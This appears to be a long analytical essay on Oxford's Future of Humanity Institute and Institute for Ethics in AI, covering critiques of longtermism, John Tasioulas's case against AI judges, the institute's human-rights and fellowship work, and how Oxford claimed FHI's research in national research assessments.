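Torres, the former longtermist who found Bostrom's 1996 email, has developed the broadest criticism of this research with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group longtermism with transhumanism, effective altruism and four related movements, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the dream of a vastly better future humanity draws attention and money away from people AI already harms, such as badly paid data workers and victims of biased systems. They also think that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, and that engineers should build systems with well-defined tasks instead.

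Some of FHI's literature lends some support to the charge about eugenics. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures, the worry that less intelligent people might have more children, though he concluded that other developments would make this irrelevant long before it had much effect. In 2014 he and Carl Shulman published a paper on selecting embryos for higher intelligence. Defenders of embryo selection argue that parents' free choices are very different from forced sterilisation. Critics can answer that free choices may still reinforce a ranking of people by intelligence, and this dispute remains open. In any case, a movement's origins can't settle whether its factual claims, such as those about the danger of engineered viruses, are true.

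Torres also criticizes the arithmetic in arguments like "Astronomical Waste". If a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs any number of present lives, a government might use that reasoning to justify neglecting or even sacrificing people. This is a serious objection to acting on the calculation alone, but it has less force against the wider study of existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also gives other reasons for that study, such as the interests of people alive today and our debts to past generations.

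FHI's defenders can answer the criticism that it neglected present harms by pointing to its rule of choosing questions that other people were neglecting. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that algorithmic bias and other unintended harms had received more attention than deliberate misuse. An institute with a few dozen staff could reasonably leave bias to others. But someone has to judge which subjects already get enough attention, and people who have never suffered from biased systems may judge badly.

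AI researchers seem to see the two kinds of concern as compatible. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. About 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in a paper on FHI's list that the division between near-term and long-term AI ethics merges several distinctions. However, it is harder for a small institute to study both kinds of harm than for a person to worry about both, and FHI published relatively little on discrimination or working conditions.

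*Democratising Risk* (2021) makes a narrower criticism. Carla Zoe Cremer, the former research scholar who called Bostrom's leadership autocratic, wrote it with Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They support studying human extinction but object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They argue that the field's usual definition of existential risk includes these values without stating them, because it counts a permanent failure to reach humanity's potential as a catastrophe, and that a small, unrepresentative group decides what this potential is. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction separately from theories about what makes the future valuable, and giving the public much more say over which risks to take.

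The critics seem right that the definition depends on a view of what is good. In a 2015 FHI report, Cotton-Barratt and Ord explicitly tied existential risk to the expected value of the future, which nobody can calculate without such a view. The best reply is that any definition includes some value judgement, even one that counts only deaths, and that a narrow definition would leave out a permanent worldwide tyranny. Researchers could answer much of the criticism by stating their assumptions and checking which conclusions hold without them.

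The assumptions matter most when someone proposes a remedy. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom suggested that some future technology might make it easy for a few people to devastate civilisation, and considered whether constant surveillance of everyone could prevent this. Cremer and Kemp worry that such measures could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom discussed this danger and did not simply recommend surveillance, but people living under it might weigh the risks differently from a research institute.

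These shared values probably did not come from the Faculty. Total utilitarianism is a minority view among philosophers, and the outside philosophers on FHI's appointment panels had no reason to prefer candidates who held it. Bostrom already had such views when he founded the institute, and FHI's later ties to effective altruism brought in staff and donors sympathetic to them. More involvement from ordinary Oxford philosophers would probably have exposed FHI to more disagreement about its values.

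## What the Institute for Ethics in AI has studied

The Ethics Institute began with a different question from FHI's, under a director who rejects the utilitarian thinking common at FHI. The University wanted philosophers to do for AI what an earlier generation had done for medicine. In an early description of the plan, the Faculty of Philosophy wrote that the rise of AI had brought us to a "tipping point" that called for a similar intervention.

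### The example of medical ethics

From about the 1970s, philosophers helped doctors and governments think about embryos, transplants and dying patients. Mary Warnock, for example, chaired the official inquiry whose 1984 report shaped British law on fertility treatment. John Tasioulas, the Ethics Institute's first director, thought no philosophers were doing this for AI. In *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI*, an interview with Pickles (2020), he said that philosophers had once taken an active part in government reports on IVF, censorship and gambling, but none had worked on a recent House of Lords report on AI.

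He also called bioethics a "cautionary tale". He said its outstanding figures knew moral and political philosophy well, whereas too much of what he heard about AI ethics rehashed the language of corporate governance or was just buzzwords. Crediting Savulescu with the point, he told the Blog of the APA that when medical ethics loses touch with philosophy, it becomes intellectually thin and turns into bureaucratic committee work. Warnock, Onora O'Neill and Jonathan Glover avoided this, he said, because they worked on medicine as part of a much broader philosophical agenda.

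Warnock did her most influential work on a committee, so committees can't be the whole problem. Tasioulas presumably worries that a committee runs out of ideas if none of its members does philosophy elsewhere.

He admits that AI ethics is harder in that AI affects law, war, art and politics as well as medicine, and he thinks nobody can credibly be an expert on the ethics of them all. So he wants researchers who combine a thorough training in one discipline with real knowledge of a particular area. The comparison has another weakness, which he did not raise in either interview. Medical ethicists advised a licensed profession that already accepted duties to its patients. Software engineers have no equivalent tradition, and their employers have a lot of money at stake, so good philosophical advice may have less effect on them.

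Tasioulas wanted a philosophy department to host the institute because of his view of medical ethics, but he did not want it to pursue remote or speculative topics. He told the same blog that in a field full of hype it was important to "resist the lure of philosophical speculations that escape the orbit of the feasible", and he relied on Oxford's computer scientists to keep the work realistic.

### What Tasioulas rejects

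In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) criticises the view that the right action is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall. He thinks many AI scientists, economists and officials take this view for granted. His main example is *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping advanced AI under human control.

If action *a* gives person *i* satisfaction uᵢ(a), the rule is to choose the action with the highest total, Σuᵢ(a). Tasioulas objects that an action can have a high total while treating a few people terribly, and asks why a Roman emperor should not feed some Christians to the lions if enough spectators enjoy it. In a made-up example, four victims lose 1,000 units each and 50,000 spectators gain a tenth of a unit each. The spectators gain 5,000 units in total and the victims lose 4,000, so the rule favours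 feeding the victims to the lions.

Preferences can also come from prejudice or false information, and people who live under oppression may learn to want very little. Tasioulas concludes that ethics has to ask what we should want and can't treat our existing wants as final. He grants that some philosophers defend improved versions of the theory, and that Russell discusses what we ought to prefer in the last few pages of his book. He complains that leading figures in AI treat a highly contested theory as if it were obvious. He calls this a suspicion, and his evidence is fairly thin, consisting of Russell's book and governments' habit of judging technologies by economic growth.

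Tasioulas similarly objects to reducing ethics to fairness between groups, personal conduct or voluntary codes. A facial recognition system that worked equally well on every face might still violate privacy. He also thinks law alone is not enough. As he told Pickles, we can always ask whether an existing law is acceptable, and people need more than legal rules to live good lives. He regards the decision to pass a law as itself an ethical question, though he does not oppose regulation.

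In a footnote, he describes effective altruism as arguably a depoliticised and ultimately conservative view of ethics. FHI's staff and donors had close ties to that movement, so the Faculty was hosting two institutes whose leaders disagreed about the basics of moral philosophy.

### What he puts in its place

Tasioulas calls his alternative "humanistic" and bases it on pluralism, procedures and participation. He uses "pluralism" to mean that friendship, achievement, justice and mercy are all valuable but can't be measured on a common scale. For example, teaching may suit someone better than surgery even though no single career is best for them. If he is right, no formula can always find the best option, and some disagreement between sensible decision-makers is acceptable.

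Pluralism also leads him to deny that human rights could be the master value for AI, because AI affects the environment and nobody has a right to some important things, such as mercy. The institute can still treat human rights as a foundation of its work, but only if they are one part of the ethics of AI among others.

The second idea is that we care how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. A patient with suspected cancer mostly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not mind whether it comes from a doctor or a program, but a defendant awaiting sentence may reasonably mind a great deal whether a person or a program decides the sentence.

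Tasioulas uses "participation" for the idea that a good life consists largely of doing worthwhile things. A government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would make people feel good without giving them good lives. So if AI takes many people's jobs, a universal basic income will not be enough unless they find something as fulfilling as work. He applies the same reasoning to democracy and thinks citizens should keep governing themselves even if experts or machines would make better decisions.

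In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) trace this way of thinking to ancient Greece and argue that Aristotle offers the most compelling framework for AI today. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Why AI Needs Aristotle* contrasts his approach with ideologies centred on economic growth, satisfying preferences, or complying with legal standards such as human rights law. Aristotle is an awkward authority on who should participate, since he defended slavery and the exclusion of women from politics, though modern Aristotelians reject those views.

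### Should people have a right to a human judge?

Tasioulas applies these ideas in most detail to the courts. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) asks whether AI should replace appeal judges rather than help them. One attraction is that AI could reduce backlogs, which stand at 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks an AI judge would be acceptable in principle if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Cass Sunstein, also an American law professor, adds that algorithms would remove "noise", or unwanted variation between decisions. In one study of the American asylum system, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although the system assigned cases to judges at random.

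Tasioulas sets mercy and democracy aside and assumes a "thin" idea of the rule of law, under which rules must be general, public, clear and stable, and officials must follow them. This choice favours machines, which ought to do well on such a test because they are consistent. He argues that we would still lose something by relying on them, because such rules are meant to respect people's ability to reason about how to act, and this ability also matters when a court applies the rules to someone.

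Tasioulas's first argument is that a litigant needs an explanation that exists, that they can understand, that justifies the decision in law, and that describes what actually produced it. Machine learning can fail at any of these points. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies partly from the presence of snow. A program called Lex Machina apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. It could predict every case correctly without using any legal reasons. A second program could write a legal justification afterwards, but Tasioulas compares this to fool's gold, because it would have played no part in the decision.

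The other two arguments would apply even to a machine that explained itself perfectly. A human judge commits to a verdict and can answer for it to the defendant. The designers of an AI judge can answer for the system in general, but none of them decided the defendant's case. Tasioulas also values the reciprocity he sees in a trial where judge and litigant live under the same law and reason with each other about what it requires.

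Tasioulas says these arguments can't show that AI should never replace a judge, and he leaves open how much weight they deserve against speed and accuracy. They are presumably stronger for a prison sentence than for a parking fine. Someone who has waited ten years for a hearing might sensibly choose an AI judge, so a right to ask for a human judge would fit Tasioulas's reasoning better than a ban on AI judges.

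The most serious challenge comes from philosophers who share his concern with how the state treats people. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automation can make citizens freer and more equal by removing officials' discretion. An asylum seeker whose fate depends on which judge they get is at the mercy of one powerful person. It may be little comfort that this person can explain the decision and take responsibility for it. An automated system would apply the same rule to everybody, and no official would have that power over the applicant.

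Tasioulas could reply that the power has only moved to the people who design the system. This is partly true, but citizens can inspect and contest a published rule more easily than a judge's temperament. The objection also exposes a weakness in his comparison of an ideal human judge with an actual machine, since real judges sometimes decide first and find their reasons later. The value of a right to a human decision probably depends on how good the available human decision-makers are.

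The explanation argument has also aged, since the chapter is based on a lecture he gave in October 2021. Language models now write legal reasons in ordinary prose that a litigant could probably understand. But those may not be the reasons that produced the answer, and a fluent explanation does not make a program answerable.

Tasioulas presented the chapter to the Australian Academy of Law in September 2025, according to the Academy's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025). In her reply, *Commentary On John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern said that the analysis confirms many judges' own intuitive understanding of judging, and that replacing judges with AI would undermine public confidence in the courts. Her support deserves some weight because she knows the job, though judges have an obvious interest in the conclusion.

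### Human rights and the other themes

On its website, the Institute for Ethics in AI lists human rights, governance, health and care, the family, and the philosophical foundations of AI, including how human and artificial intelligence differ. Its *Key themes* adds democracy, wellbeing and the environment. These headings are very broad, so particular pieces of work are better evidence of what the Institute has studied.

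The institute's most detailed recent study, a white paper titled *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025), compares laws and declarations from the EU, the Council of Europe, the United Nations, South Korea, Italy and elsewhere. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, also consulted research centres in Oxford, Geneva and Pretoria and at Harvard. He finds that most international documents on AI either state very general principles or set narrow technical rules, with too little in between. He proposes seven principles to fill the gap and recommends starting with informal agreements (soft law) instead of a treaty.

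Shany extends the case for human decisions beyond the courts. He suggests that human rights law might come to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as welfare or education, or challenge them before a human. Perhaps machines alone should never provide medical treatment, therapy, teaching, or care for children or the old if the person objects. But he notes that where AI outperforms doctors, a patient might claim a right to it under the existing right to the highest attainable standard of health.

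He acknowledges that many human rights lawyers fear "rights inflation", in which new rights weaken the old ones, and that human rights law has mostly bound governments, not the companies that build AI. The white paper proposes a policy design for systems already in use and supports it with a normative argument. Shany (2025), in *Is it time to reconsider our human rights in the age of AI?*, argues for acting soon because protections may be too expensive or even impossible to add later.

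Other members of the institute work on a similar timescale. The institute's news page *Dr Carissa Véliz* announces a framework by the law professor Ignacio Cofone for regulating "dark patterns", designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. This is also policy design, for products people use every day. The same page announces *Prophecy*, Véliz's book on the power of prediction from ancient oracles to AI. Her subject is broader and more philosophical than Cofone's, but it is not the far future either.

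Empirical work is less prominent. The clearest example is the research of Ekaterina Hertog, the sociologist of domestic work whom Tasioulas mentioned among his early appointments. She holds her post jointly with the Oxford Internet Institute. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* lists 12 academics below the senior management, from professors to postdoctoral fellows. Judging by their profiles, eight are philosophers, three are lawyers and Hertog is the only social scientist. The eight graduate scholars are more varied and include three computer scientists and three philosophers. At FHI, too, students came from a wider range of disciplines than senior staff.

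### The Accelerator Fellowship Programme and other practical work

Much of the institute's practical work comes from the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, a five-year scheme for visiting experts. It began in March 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* (2025). Schwarzman's foundation helps fund it, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Revolutionising AI Ethics* lists regulation, industry practice and public awareness as the programme's targets. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Join us* states that fellows' work should have a strong impact outside universities and match at least one of the institute's research priorities. The Oxford Martin School, a funder of FHI, had similarly pressed it for practical results.

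The first fellows included Shany; Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister; Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition; and Sunstein. By late 2026 the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Fellows* also listed Russell as a senior fellow. The programme gave fellowships to two of the people whose ideas Tasioulas had criticised most directly, which suggests that the institute does not have a party line.

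The Institute for Ethics in AI's *All Pages*, an index of the programme's website, gives a fair idea of the programme's work. Buolamwini and the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group she founded, released a report on facial recognition at the American airport security agency. The programme ran a consultation on copyright and AI, started a project with the BBC on young people's trust in AI, and held a conference in March 2026 on "civic AI", which is connected with Tang's work on digital democracy. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, hosted the programme's copyright workshop at Westminster, according to the institute.

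Caroline Green, the institute's director of research, leads the programme and specialises in health and social care. She is concerned that care workers use unregulated chatbots to write care plans. A plan contains private details about a vulnerable person, and a mistake in it could injure them. The programme has held two summits on AI in social care and a round table on health and care, and the institute has announced a partnership on caregiving with FamTech.org. This is near-term work on a problem few philosophy departments would consider theirs. The events are evidence that Green can bring people together, but not that care homes now use AI differently.

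The institute says it also produces apps and open-source code, but its description of this work gives no examples. They most likely come from the Human-Centered AI Lab, which Oxford announced a few months after it closed FHI. The philosopher Philipp Koralus runs the lab within the institute. According to Daily Nous' *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford* (2024), the lab's philosophers and technologists aim to turn philosophical concepts into software, with money from the Cosmos Institute, which the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded. Writing software is unusual for a philosophy faculty, and it suggests that the Faculty will host more than theory.

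### Has any of this changed policy?

The institute says the fellowship programme "actively enhances the quality, reach, relevance and influence of public discourse". It cites the partnership with the BBC, international discussions of digital rights and fellows' contributions to policy. In that account it does not name a law, official guideline or product that changed as a result.

The nearest thing to a test of the institute's influence is a United Nations resolution. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted, without a vote, its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI, co-sponsored by 13 states. It calls for meaningful human oversight and effective remedies, both of which Shany had discussed. The institute had held its first summit on AI and human rights the day before. But Shany, writing in the institute's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, treats the timing as incidental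 and criticises the resolution for falling short in several ways. A speech in Oxford could hardly have changed a UN text adopted the next day. The earlier consultations might have had some effect, but many other organisations had been asking for human oversight for years.

So far there is much better evidence of the institute's activity than of its effects. Stern's response to Tasioulas shows interest from a judge outside the institute, but it isn't evidence that the courts have changed. Nigel Shadbolt, who led the original proposal for the institute, advises the British government as a member of its Council for Science and Technology, but he is also one of the country's best-known computer scientists and might well hold that position if the institute did not exist. The programme was less than two years old in late 2026, and policy often takes longer than that to change.

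### From Tasioulas to Harcourt

Edward Harcourt, a philosopher at Keble College, succeeded Tasioulas as director. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director* describes the appointment as interim, for 12 months. Harcourt was in the post by 5 December 2025, so that term should have ended by early December 2026. By August 2026 the team page no longer included "Interim" in his title, and the University of Oxford's *Professor Edward Harcourt*, a profile with a photograph from that July, also lists him as director without "Interim". Other pages still had the older title. He therefore still seems to be in charge, but it is unclear whether the University has made the appointment permanent.

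Harcourt chaired the Faculty's board from 2014 to 2018, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt*. He left the post just before the period in which several former FHI staff say their relations with the Faculty worsened. He then spent four years as a research director at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, where he helped develop a programme on responsible AI. One of his stated priorities is to build the institute's relationships with the Faculty, the Humanities Division, Computer Science, government and business, which is the sort of work FHI's supporters thought it had badly neglected.

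Harcourt's intellectual interests are more abstract than Tasioulas's. His *Beyond Regulation* argues that AI ethics should do more than set limits on technology, because technology changes the values we would use to set them. A king of Prussia, offered a railway, reportedly asked why it mattered whether he reached Potsdam a few hours sooner. The railways were built anyway, and people learned to care about speed. Harcourt thinks that if AI changes what we mean by privacy or work in the same way, today's ethical standards are partly attempts to shape the future. This makes it harder to draft a bill of rights, which needs standards that will last.

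Harcourt also wants philosophers to challenge the idea that human beings are machines. He points out that factory owners treated workers as machines long before robots existed, and bureaucrats have long dreamed of replacing judgement with mechanical rules. On this view, AI partly carries out plans that people had already made. He says the mechanical picture of the mind is false, but admits he can't argue for this in a short essay. Many philosophers and psychologists would disagree with him. In *What should we do about chatbots*, Harcourt (2025) also says that the term "artificial intelligence" "smuggles in" the assumption that humans and machines share a single thing called intelligence.

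The Institute for Ethics in AI's research theme closest to his own work is "AI and humanity". It includes, for example, the question of whether a machine can really tell somebody something or only move information from place to place. This is a traditional philosophical question rather than an empirical or policy one, but it is already relevant because people ask chatbots for advice every day.

### How well the three-part claim fits

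The Ethics Institute's work is largely normative, as one would expect from the claim about the Faculty. Its philosophers ask what AI should be allowed to do, and its lawyers mostly propose rules. Those proposals count as empirical policy work in the broad sense, but few of the institute's researchers collect data.

The charge that the institute's work is abstract is only partly right. Tasioulas uses abstract arguments about autonomy to answer a concrete question about courts, and Green's work on care plans is hardly abstract. Harcourt's interests are more abstract, but the fellowship programme he oversees leans towards practical work.

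The claim about long horizons does not fit the Institute for Ethics in AI. The University of Oxford's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI* reports that Tasioulas worries less about a far-off future than about the immediate threat to human dignity and democracy. One exception is Emma Curran, a lecturer at the institute who studies our obligations to people in the far future. FHI and the institute had the same host but mostly looked at different periods, so the host probably did not decide how far ahead they looked.

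Tasioulas's questions also predate his new job. *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, from 2019, when he worked at King's College London, surveyed the field and gave special attention to whether handing a task to a machine matters in itself, apart from the results. The University knew what kind of philosopher it was appointing, though the Faculty may have shaped him long before it hired him to run an institute, since he had studied and taught philosophy at Oxford years earlier.

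His reason for concentrating on existing technology looks weaker now than it did in 2022, when he wrote that there was serious doubt about whether artificial general intelligence would emerge "within any realistically foreseeable time frame", and that the subject often distracted people from more immediate questions. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are even roughly right, an institute that studies near-term AI will have to take up some of the questions FHI studied. Russell's fellowship may be an early sign that the institute has begun to do so.

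## What the Faculty claimed credit for in national research assessments

Oxford has twice submitted FHI's work as philosophy to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the assessment that helps decide how much public research money British universities receive. FHI was already under a hiring freeze the second time. The Faculty could have left the work out if it had thought FHI's subjects unworthy of philosophers.

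### How the REF scores a department

Panels of academics grade a department on its outputs, impact and environment. Outputs are publications. Impact means effects outside universities, which the department describes in short case studies. Environment covers matters such as income, staffing and strategy, which the department describes in a statement. Price's *REF 2021 Panel criteria and working methods* gives the 2021 weights as 60% for outputs, 25% for impact and 15% for environment. Departments had to submit 2.5 outputs for every full-time post.

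On these weights, each of the eight case studies the Faculty had to submit in 2021 accounted for about 3% of its overall result. A department with 100 full-time posts would submit 250 publications, each worth 0.24%, so one case study would matter as much as 13 publications.

The Faculty therefore had a strong reason to pick its most persuasive examples, whatever it thought of the people behind them. The case studies show what the Faculty was willing to claim credit for in public, but not what its members said about FHI in private. FHI's own staff probably supplied much of the text.

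### Existential risk and the simulation argument in 2014

The REF lists seven case studies from Oxford's philosophers in 2014, two of them about Bostrom's work. One of these, "Are we living in a computer simulation?", concerned his simulation argument. Bostrom argued that if advanced civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations containing conscious people like us, at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run them, almost all that could run them choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

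The other was Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, on existential risk. It drew on five publications from 2005 to 2011, some of them very abstract. In "Anthropic Shadow", for example, Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Sandberg argued that we tend to underestimate certain dangers because the worst outcomes leave nobody to record them. Suppose a huge asteroid strikes half of 200 young planets. If intelligent life later arises on every planet that escapes, but on only one in ten of those hit, 110 planets will have someone to study the past. Only ten of those planets will show signs of a strike, so the inhabitants of all 110 would together put the risk at about 9%, when it was really 50%.

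Oxford classed the impact of this research as political, but most of its evidence is a list of invitations. Bostrom advised BAE Systems and a forum run by the US State Department, among others, and sat on a World Economic Forum council on catastrophic risks. To show an effect on an American presidential commission on bioethics, Oxford quoted a closing remark that the day had been "rich in input". Oxford's best evidence is commercial. It wrote that Bostrom's advice impressed Amlin so much that the company gave £900,000 for joint research on systemic risk. Sandberg considered that project an awkward fit for FHI, but Oxford presented it in the assessment as proof that research on human extinction was useful to business.

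Two more of the seven were close to FHI's work. One was about Giving What We Can, a charity Toby Ord co-founded, and the other was about human enhancement, FHI's main topic in its early years.

The panel gave its top grade to 60% of Oxford's impact submission and 40.9% of its publications, according to the REF's *View submission*. The impact score covers all the case studies together, so Bostrom's may have done better or worse than the rest. Even so, the Faculty had good reason to use FHI again.

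### The 2021 case study on AI

One of the Faculty's eight case studies in the REF's *Impact case study database* for 2021 is about FHI. The Faculty had prepared eleven for a trial run, according to the University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, so it presumably ranked FHI's above the three it dropped.

The Faculty cites six pieces of research in the University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*. Four are *Superintelligence*, the windfall clause, the report on malicious uses of AI, and Armstrong and Orseau's paper on AI systems that an operator can safely interrupt. The other two are a 2017 article by Bostrom on what would happen if AI developers shared more of their work openly, and a 2020 chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on public policy and superintelligent AI.

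Only the article on openness and the chapter on public policy carry the note "listed in REF2". REF (2020) uses that code for outputs, so the Faculty also entered these two for grading as publications. Both are about policy, which suggests the Faculty did not recognise only pure philosophy. They are also fairly conventional academic work, a journal article and a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection, and FHI's director was an author of both. The Faculty may have thought less of the malicious use report and the two conference papers, or it may just have had limited room and preferred a professor's work to that of junior researchers and outsiders.

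The case study gives most space to the influence of *Superintelligence*, before turning to Parliament. Oxford reports more than 250,000 copies sold and over 7 million people reached, and quotes members of the public who said the book had changed their minds about AI. It also mentions an author whose own book grew out of reading Bostrom's.

### Checking a claim about Parliament

Oxford claims that Owen Cotton-Barratt's testimony "informed" a recommendation by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for a standing commission on AI. The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, does recommend one, to work out principles for AI and advise the government on regulation. It also quotes Cotton-Barratt several times, for instance on how hard it is to explain a machine's decisions and on privacy in health care.

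But the committee credits the idea of a commission to other evidence. FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two other organisations had jointly asked in writing for a "Warnock-Style" commission, modelled on the IVF inquiry. Future Advocacy suggested the same. Nesta, an innovation charity, had proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission" with powers like those of the old Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Nesta's plan looks like the closer model, because the MPs wanted a permanent body and Warnock's inquiry ended once it had reported.

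The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records another possible influence. Earlier on the day Cotton-Barratt appeared, Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group, praised Warnock's commission as a good model. Cotton-Barratt told the MPs it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions, and that any rules they made now should still work if AI became much more capable.

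The claim is therefore roughly fair but generous. FHI contributed to the recommendation, mainly through a document it wrote with others, which Oxford did not cite for this claim. Oxford also made two minor errors with dates. Cotton-Barratt gave evidence on 24 May 2016, not 24 March, and the committee published its report in October 2016, not 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. More importantly, Oxford put the recommendation under the heading of changed policy, but a committee of MPs can only advise the government, and Oxford does not claim that the government ever set up the commission.

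The other two parliamentary claims are similar. A House of Lords committee that heard Bostrom testify in 2017 later recommended more funding for doctorates in AI, which almost any university would have asked for. It also wanted applicants for research money to show they had considered how others might misuse their work, which is much closer to FHI's own concerns. A cross-party parliamentary group quoted Dafoe's remark that AI is both a national and an international issue before recommending that Britain study what other countries were doing. That was sensible, but the group could easily have recommended it without him.

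### DeepMind, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy

Oxford's evidence that FHI changed institutions' policies consists largely of talks. Bostrom spoke at DeepMind, the Bank of England, a group of senior financiers called the G30 and a Chinese congress on AI. The web pages Oxford cites can show that he gave these talks, but not that anyone changed a policy afterwards. The link with DeepMind is firmer because it produced the paper on interruptible systems. Orseau, the co-author from DeepMind, said there was "no doubt" that the company and FHI would work together again. In their report, the MPs also mentioned this work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch". Oxford could have used the mention as evidence but didn't.

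The claim about OpenAI concerns an April 2020 report on how AI developers can support their promises with evidence that others can check. OpenAI said it would adopt several of the recommendations, a more definite result than a talk. Oxford credits "researchers at FHI led by Miles Brundage", but according to its own staff table, Brundage left the University in August 2018. He was working for OpenAI when the report came out. Dafoe, Prunkl and others from FHI contributed, so Oxford had a real share in the work, though a smaller one than its wording suggests.

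The claim about philanthropy is the best supported. Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million since 2015 to reducing risks from advanced AI. In 2016, years before Oxford needed evidence for the REF, its chief executive had named *Superintelligence* as one of the reasons he came to take those risks seriously. In an October 2020 email, the foundation added that Bostrom's work on astronomical waste had been an important factor in its early interest in the long-run future. Oxford did not mention in the case study that Open Philanthropy was also FHI's largest donor. That funding weakens the email as evidence more than the earlier statement, since a donor is unlikely to criticise an institute it has funded.

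The Faculty used "Astronomical Waste", one of Bostrom's most abstract papers, as evidence of practical effect. Evidently it did not think that a paper on settling other galaxies would hurt its credibility with a national panel.

The published results don't show how the panel graded the case study. According to Leiter Reports' *REF 2021 results for philosophy* (2022), Oxford came 19th among philosophy departments in 2021 and first for "research power", a measure that also increases with size.

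### Cambridge's claim to the same research

Cambridge also entered its work on existential risk under philosophy. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* claims credit for the same report on malicious uses of AI, written by people from both universities. Unlike Oxford, Cambridge argued that the report had changed a company's behaviour, citing OpenAI's delay in publishing some of its results in early 2019. It also claimed that its researchers had created a parliamentary group for future generations, and quoted the group's coordinator as saying that the group would not exist without their research.

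Cambridge made much the same choice in its philosophy submission under the same rules, so Oxford's choice may reflect the rewards for impact more than any special sympathy for FHI among its philosophers.

### Staff, income and strategy

The environment statement is more useful than the case studies for judging FHI's place in the Faculty, because the Faculty uses it to describe all its research centres side by side. The statement's income figures cover the assessment period, which began in 2013.

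| Centre | Staff | Research income | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 34 | £8.2m | £1.3m |
| Uehiro Centre | 21 | £7.7m | £1.4m |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 12 | £2.7m | £1.8m |
| Ethics Institute | 6 | Not given | Not given |

The Faculty's research income for those years was £27.0 million, according to the REF's *Environment submissions database*. FHI brought in about 30% of it, and FHI, GPI and the Uehiro Centre together brought in more than two thirds.

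These numbers do not support Ough's statement that FHI had outgrown the Faculty. The Faculty counted more than 150 philosophers, 55 of them professors or associate professors. But FHI may have produced more than its share of paperwork. The Faculty wrote that good administrative support was particularly important because its centres were making it grow so fast, and that it had to find office space before it could let them expand. This fits the explanation that an overloaded office caused the freeze. The Faculty also wrote that its Board decides where to make appointments, so the Board is the most likely source of the freeze.

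In its plans for the next five years, the Faculty chose the Ethics Institute as the "flagship example" of its interdisciplinary research. It wrote that the new institute would build on some of FHI's and the Uehiro Centre's work but have a broader scope, with posts shared with the Oxford Internet Institute and the Blavatnik School of Government. The Faculty also told its assessors that FHI would develop its links with computer science, international relations and the biosciences, which is evidence against reading the new institute as a replacement for FHI. This stated plan also ran against any wish to pull FHI back towards philosophy.

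### The submission and the freeze

Universities originally had until 27 November 2020 to submit to the REF. Because of the pandemic, the REF moved the deadline to 31 March 2021 and counted impact up to the end of 2020. Oxford was still collecting evidence for the case study in October 2020. The freeze on FHI's hiring began in late 2020, which left Oxford several months to revise the case study before the deadline.

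The Faculty does not mention the freeze in its environment statement. It describes FHI's Research Scholars Programme in the present tense, as taking in eight to ten people a year, although by Ough's account the freeze had stopped FHI from recruiting anyone. Someone may have written the passage before the freeze and never updated it. The Faculty may also have expected the freeze to be short.

The two decisions are compatible, although the overlap looks hypocritical. A faculty can be proud of an institute's work and still conclude that it can't manage any more of the institute's staff. The REF also rewards past work, so Oxford could claim credit for Brundage's research long after he had left, and could benefit from FHI's existing publications even if FHI didn't grow or survive.

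### Journal papers and ideas that could improve the world

Niel Bowerman told Ough that the Faculty valued journal papers, while FHI valued ideas that would improve the world. The case studies seem to contradict this, since the Faculty used such ideas to raise its assessment score.

Both can be true because the Faculty needed only eight case studies for a department of more than 150 people, and a small group could choose them once every several years. Cambridge noted that the underlying research had to reach only two stars out of four, so a policy report could support an excellent case study even if the panel would have given it a mediocre grade as a publication. Publications still made up 60% of the score, and every candidate for a post has to show some.

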